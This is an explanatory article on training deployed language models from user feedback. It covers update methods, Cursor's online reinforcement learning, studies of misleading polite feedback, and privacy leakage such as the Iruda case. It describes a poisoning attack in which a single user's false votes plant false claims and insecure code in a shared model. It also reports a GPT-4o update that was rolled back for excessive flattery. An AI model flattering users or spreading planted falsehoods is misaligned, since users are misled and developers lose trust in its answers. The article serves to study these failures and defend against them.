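# Learning from human corrections in deployed AI: privacy leakage, catastrophic forgetting and behavioural drift

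## How a deployed system learns from its users

Learning from user feedback means training an AI model further on the reactions of people who already use it. Most models trained this way are language models, programs that write text one word or word-fragment (a token) at a time by computing how probable each possible next token is. User feedback is anything a user does that a developer takes as a judgement of an output, such as pressing a thumbs-down button, rewriting a paragraph, accepting a suggested line of code, or typing "no, that's wrong". A user correction is more informative than other feedback because it shows what the output should have been, either in words or through an edit.

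Companies tried training chatbots on public conversations well before the current assistants. Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and said it would get smarter as people talked to it. Users sent it racist and abusive material, it posted more of the same, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. How much of this was learning remains unclear, because some of the worst posts came from a command that made the bot repeat whatever a user typed, and Microsoft never published a full technical account. Meta separated collecting conversations from training on them when it opened BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022. It asked users to rate the replies and kept the conversations of those who agreed. In 2023 its researchers trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on that collection.

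### Where the lesson is kept

Whether Tay learned or merely repeated what users said matters because a system can store a lesson inside its model or outside it. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that computes with them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with a sentence that breaks off before saying which way a woman turned instead of left. An untrained model completes the sentence almost at random. Training makes many small adjustments to the weights, over millions of sentences, until "right", "around" and "back" become the probable endings.

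Suppose a receptionist at a British clinic asks a chat assistant to write to a patient about an appointment on 3 April. The assistant writes the date as 04/03, and the receptionist replies that the clinic puts the day first, so it should be 03/04. The developer can use this correction without changing the model's weights, by adding text to the model's input. The developer can add a line about dates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The product can also save a note about this user and insert it into her later chats, a feature vendors usually call memory. Or the software can look up the clinic's style guide and insert the relevant page before the question, which is called retrieval.

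A model update, by contrast, changes the weights through further training. The developer saves the result as a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights at one moment, and can test it, release it or restore it later.

Only a model update can cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities after training on new material. The weights that determine how the assistant writes a date also affect its French, its arithmetic and its refusals of dangerous requests. Training on a batch of corrected letters changes those weights to make the corrected letters more probable, and unless the developer adds something to protect the other abilities, the calculation does not account for damage to them. Adding text to the model's input leaves the weights unchanged, so if the note about dates is removed, the model computes exactly the probabilities it computed before. The Oxford Martin AI Governance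 Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that a developer can delete a harmful document, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

Measurements in *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) seem to contradict this. *CLaaS* describes a prototype that trains a model while it serves requests, and compares it with in-context learning, where the model only reads examples from earlier tasks. A model of 8 billion weights went through 100 scenarios in five groups, and in each it had to follow complex rules while a second model tried to persuade it to break them. The paper defines "forgetting" as the drop from the model's best score on a group, once it had reached that group, to its score on the same group at the end, averaged over the first four groups. In-context learning lost 8.9 percentage points,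 and three methods of updating weights lost between 4.2 and 8.3. So adding examples can make a model worse at tasks it had just managed, and on this test it did so at least as much as training did. But the damage comes from the examples the model reads, so removing them restores the original model, with its original score of 27.2%. The best of the trained versions finished at 75.2%, which helps explain why developers want to change weights.

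### The path of one correction

The clinic receptionist's reply has to pass through six stages before it can change the assistant for anyone else: capture, filtering, conversion, update, testing and release.

When a user submits feedback, the company can collect the surrounding conversation as well. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may send the entire conversation to training. Anthropic also stores the whole related conversation. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, feedback can include the last 24 hours of chats, even if the user has turned off the setting that saves activity. Feedback about a date therefore includes Mrs Adeyemi's name and perhaps the reason for her appointment.

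Filtering is meant to keep sensitive data in users' chats out of training. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes unlinking a chat from the user's account before using it, then filtering or obscuring sensitive data. Unlinking the account is the easier step, because a tool has to recognise a patient's name in the body of a letter before it can remove it. Developers also filter for quality, since some corrections are wrong.

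Next the developer turns the reply into training data. It can train the model to imitate the corrected letter, or pair the two letters, marking the corrected one as preferred and the original as rejected. Or software can classify the reply as a sign of dissatisfaction and give the original letter a low score, which records the disapproval but not the information about day and month. At this stage, human reviewers at Google judge whether responses in a subset of chats were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve later responses.

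To update the model, the program calculates which direction to move each weight it is training to make the wanted output more probable, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. It does this for many examples at once, so a single correction rarely determines the result, which depends on the pattern across thousands of corrections.

The developer tests the new checkpoint before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the company's checks for ChatGPT at that time: fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, hands-on trials by staff, safety tests, and finally an A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. If the results are satisfactory, the developer moves all traffic to the new checkpoint but keeps the old one in case it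 needs a rollback (putting an earlier checkpoint back into service). In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, too eager to please. The release finished on a Friday, and the rollback began the following Monday and took about 24 hours.

### Four kinds of update

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer supplies a prompt and a good answer, and training raises the probability of each token of that answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each one. The clinic's corrected letter could serve as the good answer without changes.

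In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs instead of writing ideal answers. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score preferred outputs higher. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores, so a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance and a two-point lead to 88%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In practice, several scores compete. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of conduct and whether users like the answer, and says the relative weight of these signals shapes the resulting behaviour.

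Direct preference learning trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. It compares the model in training with a reference model, usually the version from which training started. For each pair, it measures how much more probable each answer has become relative to the reference, and widens the gap in favour of the preferred answer. In DPO (direct preference optimisation), the best-known method, a wider gap always improves the training objective, but by less and less. A variant called IPO (identity preference optimisation) sets a target for the gap and penalises overshooting it.

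Training an adapter limits which weights change. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might train two thin tables of 4,096 by 16, together about 131,000 numbers, and add their product to the large one. That is less than 1% as many numbers to train. The developer can combine an adapter with any of the other three methods, and can remove it to restore the original model exactly. Fallah and colleagues' system trained an adapter in the background and loaded each new version into the running server. While an adapter is in place, however, it affects every answer, so a badly trained one can still suppress earlier abilities.

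RLHF discourages the new model from moving far from a reference model by subtracting a penalty from the reward during training. The penalty grows with the distance between the two models' probabilities, and the standard measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is calculated by multiplying the new model's probability for each possible output by the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability, then adding up the results.

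The clinic's dates give a case with only two outcomes. Say the reference model writes the day first half the time and the month first half the time, and the updated model writes the day first 90% of the time. Then

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37.

Identical models would give zero. A model that always put the day first would give ln 2, or about 0.69, the highest value possible if the old model did so half the time. The result also depends on the direction of the comparison, and measuring from the old model to the new one gives 0.51.

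Developers control how far user feedback can change the model by choosing β, the number that multiplies the penalty for diverging from the original model. Suppose the original model writes day-first and month-first dates equally often, and a day-first date earns a reward of 1 and a month-first date earns 0. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is then to write the day first 73% of the time with β = 1, and 98% of the time with β = 0.25. Developers average the divergence over many prompts, which can hide large changes on rare ones. A model that changes completely on one prompt in a thousand and not at all on the rest shows an average divergence close to zero.

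### Cursor's updates within a day

The company behind Cursor, an AI code editor, has described this loop in more detail than most and runs it unusually fast. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and every suggestion shown is either accepted or rejected.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how users' responses to code suggestions become a training signal. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with a better than one-in-four chance of acceptance, and nobody has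 to program that threshold in. The real reward also takes account of the size of a suggestion, among other things. This is reinforcement learning on user feedback, but it doesn't need a reward model trained on people's comparisons, because the reward comes from users' keystrokes.

This method requires frequent releases because the calculation for adjusting the weights is valid only for suggestions that came from the current weights. After each adjustment, the company has to release the new checkpoint to collect fresh data. For Tab, a round of release and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes over the same amount of typing, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the gain came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

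Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, a larger model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor trains on live use because a company can accurately simulate the computer that runs the code, but not the person giving the instructions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions with the current checkpoint, turns them into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The whole process takes about five hours.

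Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and delays fell by 10.3%. It gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures. The figures also measure what users tolerate, so they would not reveal a fault that stays in a project's code for months. The first two closely resemble the user reactions Cursor trains on, and in at least two cases that training rewarded behaviour the company then had to correct. Composer 1.5 is also no longer the current model, as Cursor has released Composer 2.5.

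Learning from users may be easiest in coding, where feedback is clear. Gradient Flow's newsletter article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* points out that code compiles or fails and that a developer keeps a patch or rewrites it. The article counts more than 20 startups working on some form of learning after release. Gradient Flow guesses that routine weight updates will become common first in busy, valuable lines of work with similarly clear feedback. It also expects many teams to adopt stored memories and revised instructions, which are cheaper than weight updates and easier to inspect and undo. Cursor's Composer usually gets feedback from the user within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future versions to work alone for hours before anyone looks at the result.

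### Tested releases at the large chat services

The large chat services also train on what users do, but they release updates less often. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative summarises their practice as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The receptionist can correct the assistant a hundred times in an afternoon without changing its weights. The developer may collect her corrections and later use them to train a new version, which she then receives. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, about one every ten weeks. At its fastest rate, Cursor could release more than 300 checkpoints in ten weeks.

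On a help page revised in March 2026, OpenAI writes that it improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out, and that it does not train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic (2026) presents Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, released in September, and Haiku 5.5, released in October, as separate models with their own test results, and lists user data as actual or possible training material for all three. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), an EU disclosure form for Claude Opus 5, chats and coding sessions can enter training when users submit feedback or bug reports or otherwise allow it. Anthropic reports on the form that it trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, but does not give the share that came from users. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, quoted by the policy group Open Future in *5 + 3 +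 3 = 0 transparency*, also lists users' interactions with the model as training data.

A model's weights can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers that model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Outsiders find it hard to tell how often such changes happen, a complaint the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also makes. In January 2026 it judged that truly continual learning, in which weights change as people use the system, had not arrived at scale in the most advanced models. Cursor falls between occasional updates and continual learning. It still trains in batches and tests every checkpoint before release, but a test result may describe the model in service for only a few hours.

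At either speed, the clinic's correction can do harm in three ways once it enters the weights. The model may memorise the letter, so that someone can later get it to reproduce Mrs Adeyemi's name and appointment, which is called privacy leakage. Training on many such letters may make the assistant much worse at something it used to do well, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Repeated updates that favour whatever pleased users may move the assistant's behaviour away from what its developer intended, which is called behavioural drift.

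## Mistaken, polite and hostile feedback

The receptionist's complaint about the date was useful feedback because she could see the letter and knew the clinic's rule. If the assistant had also booked the appointment, but in the wrong doctor's calendar, she would have seen only a confirmation, typed "lovely, thank you" and closed the chat. Software that takes thanks as a sign of success would then train the model to book appointments the same way.

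The meaning of a user's reaction depends on whether they could check the result, whether they are right about it, how polite they are, and whether they want the assistant to change for everyone or only for them. People thank an assistant for trying, tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and sometimes "correct" true statements.

Even a few misread reactions can do damage that grows from one update to the next. Suppose the software accepts 60% of successful attempts as lessons and, by mistake, 5% of failed ones. An assistant that succeeds at 60 tasks in 100 then produces 36 good lessons and 2 bad ones, so about 5% of its training material is wrong. If it succeeds at only 20, it produces 12 good lessons and 4 bad ones, so 25% is wrong. If it succeeds at only 4, bad lessons outnumber good ones by two to one. The software accepts the same percentages throughout, but each fall in the assistant's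 success rate puts more failures into the next batch of training material.

### What real chat logs contain

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two public collections of chats for unsolicited feedback. WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, while LMSYS-Chat-1M users were mostly trying out and comparing models. The researchers hand-labelled the user messages in 109 conversations, except each opening request. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, but that share is probably too high for the whole collection because these conversations came from an earlier study that had labelled feedback in them.

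Most of this feedback was negative. Users rephrased the request, asked for something missing from the answer, or said the answer was wrong, sometimes explaining how to correct it. Refusals explained little of the dissatisfaction, because they made up less than 3% of answers in every group the researchers sampled.

Feedback is common, but software has trouble finding it. Two of the researchers agreed well on which messages contained feedback (a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, was given the same conversations and some labelled examples. It found 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

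Praise was also an unreliable guide. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random requests, and when the researchers read them, they found users praising the model for not refusing an improper request. Many of the praised LMSYS answers came from jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) in which the user was encouraging the model to continue. A developer who rewards whatever users praise will also reward those answers.

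Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. They had GPT-4o-mini write better answers for 20,000 conversations, either with the user's complaint in view or from the original request alone, and trained two older 7-billion-weight models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the results. With WildChat data, the models trained on answers written with the complaint in view scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions (6.86 instead of 6.38 for Vicuna, and 6.32 instead of 5.77 for Mistral). They scored lower on WildBench, which uses longer and more detailed requests from real users (23.4 instead of 28.0 for Vicuna, and 31.8 instead of 51.7 for Mistral). One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely. The abstract of an earlier version,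 *Implicit User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, also links the usefulness of feedback to the quality of the user's first prompt.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that the feedback is better than it looks and the scoring is at fault. They planted a single error in each of a set of good answers. For example, they removed the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so that it would have deleted every account. They then asked models to revise the answers with and without feedback, and repeated the test on complaints from real chats. There, Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, did so 53% of the time with feedback and 26% without.

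A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the revisions in pairs. In the real cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of pairs written by Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of those written by Qwen3-8B. Revisions made without feedback more often changed the style, which the judge seemed to favour. Developers who use such a judge to decide which feedback to keep may discard the corrections their models most need.

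The title claims more than the experiments support. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the planted errors without feedback and 95.6% with it, so a capable model needed feedback for only a minority of errors. The results on real complaints rely on an automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed, which agreed poorly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for planted errors). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested revisions without training a model on them. A model also judged both benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, including the one on which feedback helped, so a biased judge does not easily explain why the two results point in opposite directions.

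Even a sound complaint may apply only to the person who made it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. They had a model decide which of the real complaints applied to anyone asking the same question, and it kept 47.9%.

### Learning from the follow-up message

From a thumbs-down, the developer can tell that something in the clinic's letter was wrong, but not which part. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, recover that detail from the model. They start from the observation that a chatbot can often fix its answer once it has read a complaint.

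They run the same model twice over the answer it has already given. In one run it sees the conversation up to the request. In the other it also sees the user's follow-up, with a note saying that this is a future message it should use as a guide. The model doesn't write anything new in either run. It only computes how probable each token of the old answer is, given the tokens before it. The training signal for a token is

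signal = ln(probability with the follow-up ÷ probability without it).

Training makes a token more probable if its signal is positive and less probable if it is negative.

In the letter dated 04/03, using invented probabilities, the model gives "04" a probability of 0.50 as the start of the date without the follow-up, and 0.05 after reading that the clinic puts the day first. The signal is ln(0.05/0.50) ≈ −2.30. The slash has a probability of 0.99 in both runs, so its signal is zero. The "03" that follows drops from 0.96 to 0.90, a signal of about −0.06. The probabilities for Mrs Adeyemi's name and the greeting barely change. Nearly all the signal therefore applies to the decision to start with the month, and as "04" becomes less likely, "03" is the obvious replacement.

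The developer then removes the follow-up and trains the model to behave as though it had read the follow-up. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation. This is self-distillation because the model imitates its own behaviour when given more information. On average, the token signals move the weights in the same direction as directly reducing the KL divergence between the two runs.

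Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that another group selected because they contained feedback. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following exact instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. It did no worse on the mathematics, coding, writing and knowledge tests. With conversations picked at random, the gains were smaller and the score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The 4-billion-parameter version gained more on AlpacaEval but also lost a little on those hard questions.

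Irrelevant messages do little harm. In the examples the researchers examined, the signal was close to zero when the user changed the subject, for instance by asking for 27 × 4 after receiving a draft email. But if the receptionist wrongly insists that the appointment is on 5 April and the model defers to her, the correct date becomes less probable in the second run, and training stores her mistake in the weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot by itself tell benign from adversarial feedback. The method also adapts quickly. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the 4-billion-weight model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. That is useful in a personal assistant, but in a shared model one person's taste would change the answers everyone else gets.

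*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLIFT, a method meant to decide how widely each piece of feedback should apply. The model splits a user's follow-up into separate points and compares each with the original request. A point is a "Fix" if every fully acceptable answer would have to satisfy it, and a "Spec" if it only narrows the choice among acceptable answers. Anything unclear, contradictory or unrelated is "Null", and the model learns nothing from it. In the paper's example, correcting a fact is a Fix, asking for a kitchen analogy is a Spec, and asking for an unrelated poem is Null.

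Fixes train one adapter by self-distillation, with a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. Specs train another adapter, which takes the request and the draft answer and either leaves the draft alone or suggests a change. Whether a correction is a Fix or a Spec can depend on one detail of the request. Putting the day first in the clinic's date is arguably a Fix if the request mentions a British clinic. Otherwise the rule is a Spec, and treating it as a Fix would teach the assistant to write day-first dates for Americans.

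On MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while plain self-distillation raised it to 49.6. For a 14-billion-weight Mistral model, SLIFT raised the score from 49.8 to 53.2, while plain self-distillation lowered it to 48.7. The Mistral model scored about two points lower when Specs and Fixes went through the same adapter. The gains were less even with feedback from real chats. The Mistral model gained almost four points on exact instructions, but its win rate over the answers originally logged for held-out user requests rose by only about one point.

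Li and colleagues also compared the feedback from simulated and real users. They counted feedback as fully usable if it was about the answer, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated users gave fully usable feedback on 97.0% of tasks, against 50.4% for real users. Matching the two sets by type of task hardly narrowed the gap (96.7% against 54.0%). Simulated users are easier to learn from than real ones, so there is particular reason to doubt a method that fails with simulated users.

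### A year of nightly updates

Most of this research measures one or two rounds of training. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) follows the loop of feedback and training for much longer, in 127 simulated runs lasting 14 days to a year. It is a single-author preprint from November 2026 that uses very small models and simulated users, so it can show how such a loop fails but not how often commercial products fail.

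The models were two versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion weights, both small enough for a phone. On each simulated day the model attempted 30 tasks and the user commented on each attempt. A judge chose which attempts were good enough to learn from, and overnight the program trained an adapter on them, mixed with examples from recent training (replay). Most runs used the smaller model and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a product that fits a request. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the model's purchases matched 50 test requests.

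The judges had access to different information. One had the true outcome, which no deployed system would have. Another read the user's stated verdict without error. The model could also judge its own work, with or without the user's words. Kongsilp also built a separate reader model, which received the request and the user's reaction but not the result, and whose weights stayed fixed during a run. Of its three versions, one learned from the satisfaction labels of a single dataset, one learned from a larger model's judgements, and one had to determine whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result and, if so, how good the result was.

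| What decided the lessons | Simulated user | Average score on day 14 | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain | 63.2 | A separate year-long run stayed between 55 and 64 after day 14 |
| User's verdict, read without error | Plain | 41.6 | Individual runs ranged from 14 to 61 |
| The model alone | Plain | 27.0 | Had averaged 55 on day 7 |
| The model, with the user's words | Plain | 23.1 | Separate year-long runs averaged 5 at the end |
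| Single-dataset reader | Plain | 39.7 | Learned from at most 7 attempts per run |
| Reader taught by a larger model | Realistic | 22.5 | Three of five runs collapsed |
| Two-question reader | Realistic | 45.1 | Averaged 14.7 by day 60 |
| No learning | Plain | 14.2 | |

When the model judged itself, it improved quickly for a week and then lost most of the gain. Four adapter designs, including some meant to protect earlier learning, showed the same decline. In the year-long runs, the model that also received user feedback peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and returned to its starting level by day 14. Three of the five runs ended the year at zero.

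Polite users caused the worst failures. Kongsilp replaced the plain user, who gave one fixed kind of reply to each outcome, with one who might complain, say something vague, or thank the assistant and give up. One shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper said that was fine, thanked it warmly for trying, and left. The reader taught by a larger model gave this reaction the top score with 92% confidence, so the model learned from the failed attempt as if it had succeeded. Three of the five runs with this reader learned from between one and three such give-ups on the first night. They scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, and at least 96% of everything they learned came from failed attempts.

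The two-question reader was much better than its predecessor at distinguishing thanks for the effort from approval of the result. On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for its predecessor. That test somewhat overstates the reader's accuracy, because its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the polite give-up that had caused the trouble. The reader also missed more real approval, recognising 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for its predecessor. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, and one collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four later fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for runs judged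 by the true outcome. Kongsilp does not know whether this scarcity caused the decline, and suggests testing it by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

No reader can infer from a user's feedback what the user didn't know. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the simulated customer talks to the assistant but cannot see the database where the booking or order changes. The two-question reader mostly interpreted these customers' feedback correctly, since their thanks were sincere, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures that the customer had thanked the assistant for. One customer asked the assistant to cancel all their upcoming flights, thanked it, and left with the task incomplete. Over 30 days, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's overall score fell from 23% to 4%.

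Not all of that fall can be blamed on misplaced thanks, because runs that learned only from true successes on τ²-bench also fell, from 23% to 13%. With three runs on each side, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The misleading feedback had its clearest effect on airline tasks, which both sets of runs had trained on. There, the model trained on true outcomes finished at 35%, and the model trained on customers' reactions finished at 2%.

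Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, as Kongsilp points out, because a model that has already collapsed can only produce failed attempts to learn from. Leaving out the runs judged by the true outcome weakens it to −0.61. The first night gives a better test, since all the runs started from about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a reader model, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the remaining 12 ended at 28 or higher.

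The WebShop results may exaggerate how easily a model collapses, because the model learned almost only to complete a purchase, and such a simple habit can be learned and lost quickly. It bought something in 19% of test tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks with the true outcome as judge, while the quality of what it bought hardly changed. The comparison between judges is also imperfect, because with every judge except the true outcome, the model got a second try at failed WebShop tasks and was trained on the resulting pairs of answers.

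Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and ignoring unclear reactions. The paper also proposes learning from what people do, since someone who praises a pair of shoes only to be polite won't buy them. Returns and cancellations could later reveal failures that the user missed at the time. Cursor's record of accepted and rejected suggestions already provides this kind of signal, but programmers can accept bad code, just as customers can thank an assistant for a booking that failed.

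### Deliberate false feedback

Some users may mislead a system on purpose. Supplying false training material to change a model is called poisoning, and it usually requires access to the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one user with an ordinary account could in principle poison a model using only prompts and up or down votes. After training on feedback that included this user's votes, the shared model also gave altered answers to other people's questions.

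In the experiments, false feedback raised the share of multiple-choice questions on which a model endorsed an invented claim about an imaginary animal from 5% to as much as 65%. The model also picked up false financial news and insecure programming habits. The amount of false feedback mattered more than its share of the total. Even when honest feedback outnumbered it a hundred to one, the model chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before any false feedback. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests before releasing an update would not have noticed the problem.

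The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It wrote the insecure code in 60% of open-ended answers, but on invented facts and false news it mostly went back to its earlier answers. Even in a preliminary trial where half of 10,000 training examples were hostile, only 16% of its answers contained the false material. The effect also depended on the training method. Most experiments used KTO, which trains the model on single good or bad votes. With DPO, the multiple-choice effect was only about 11%. Hillel and colleagues' figures show a large gap between the two methods, although they call the results comparable.

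The main results come from one open model of 7 billion weights, with checks on a second of similar size. Nobody has shown publicly that the same attack works against a large commercial assistant, whose developer may filter feedback in ways that outsiders cannot see. Hillel and colleagues reported the weakness to major providers and called for stronger defences, but did not test any.

The simplest defence is to cap how much feedback from one user can enter an update. This fits their finding, because collecting more honest feedback does little to dilute a fixed number of false votes, whereas a cap reduces that number directly. If a developer accepts five items per person, someone who needs hundreds must control dozens of accounts. The cap therefore works only as well as the developer can recognise that those accounts belong to one person. Unlinking chats from accounts to protect privacy makes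 this harder, unless the developer applies the cap first.

Outlier filters flag feedback that departs from the usual pattern, such as many votes on one narrow subject or votes that contradict those of most other users. They will also flag feedback from honest people with unusual needs. For example, a receptionist who rightly corrects the date in forty letters in an afternoon looks much like someone running a hostile campaign. A developer can hold such feedback for review instead of deleting it.

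Reviewers can check a claim against a reliable source before it enters training, and programs can scan proposed code for known security faults. Human review is too slow to cover every vote, so it makes most sense for feedback that would change the model's factual claims, security practices or advice about money and health. A second model can review feedback more cheaply, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest it will sometimes prefer a polished answer to a correct one.

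Caps, filters and reviews reduce the risk but don't show how much remains. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) aims for a mathematical guarantee against someone who adjusts false data while the system is still learning. One of its experiments uses human ratings of how helpful and correct answers are. The reward model in that experiment is far simpler than a commercial one. It uses an existing language model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, then computes the score as a weighted sum of them. A guarantee for this kind of reward model does not cover a language model with billions of weights that trains on its users' votes.

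## How private data from feedback is memorised

Honest, accurate feedback can also do harm. When the receptionist corrects the date in Mrs Adeyemi's letter, the true date makes her correction both useful for training and a privacy risk. A model has memorised a training example if someone can later make it reproduce the example exactly or almost exactly.

Corrections reveal more than most of the text a model trains on. People correct what the model got wrong, so corrections tend to contain details it could not have predicted, such as the spelling of a surname or the right dose of a drug. Supervised fine-tuning has the strongest effect on those details because it minimises −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. This loss is 0.69 for a token assigned a probability of one half and 6.9 for a token assigned one in a thousand. The same correction may also appear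 many times in the training data, for example when a receptionist has to fix the same surname in every letter.

User corrections are also recent. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, expect the data for reward models to contain the highest proportion of sensitive material, partly because large providers often collect it continuously from their users. Recent data can be more harmful to leak. For example, leaking the details of an appointment does more damage before it takes place than ten years later. Pappu and colleagues did not test whether models also leak recent examples more easily than old ones.

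### The Iruda chatbot

On 28 April 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator penalised Scatter Lab for building a chatbot on private messages, as Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes. The chatbot, Iruda, had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. Scatter Lab had trained Iruda's model on about 9.4 billion messages that some 600,000 people had written on KakaoTalk, a messaging app. The company had collected the messages through two of its other apps and had made no effort to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in them.

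Iruda could repeat a stranger's private message word for word without having memorised it. Scatter Lab had also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, and programmed Iruda to choose its replies from there. The regulator's findings cover how the company collected and used the messages, but not how much of the text someone could have recovered from the model's weights. Scatter Lab decided to discard both the database and the model (Koo, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*).

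Automatic filtering also failed when Scatter Lab posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub together with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. The messages revealed 22 first names, 34 locations and the relationships between some of the people. The company told Asia Economy that its automatic process for removing identifying details had missed some.

The regulator found eight violations and rejected the company's claim that users had consented. It imposed a fine of 55.5 million won and a penalty of 47.8 million won, about $92,900 in total, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded users damages of up to 400,000 won each. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *South Korea* reports that the court rejected the company's argument that it had disguised people's identities well enough. Lee (2025) reported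 in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that Scatter Lab appealed.

### Telling memorisation from a good guess

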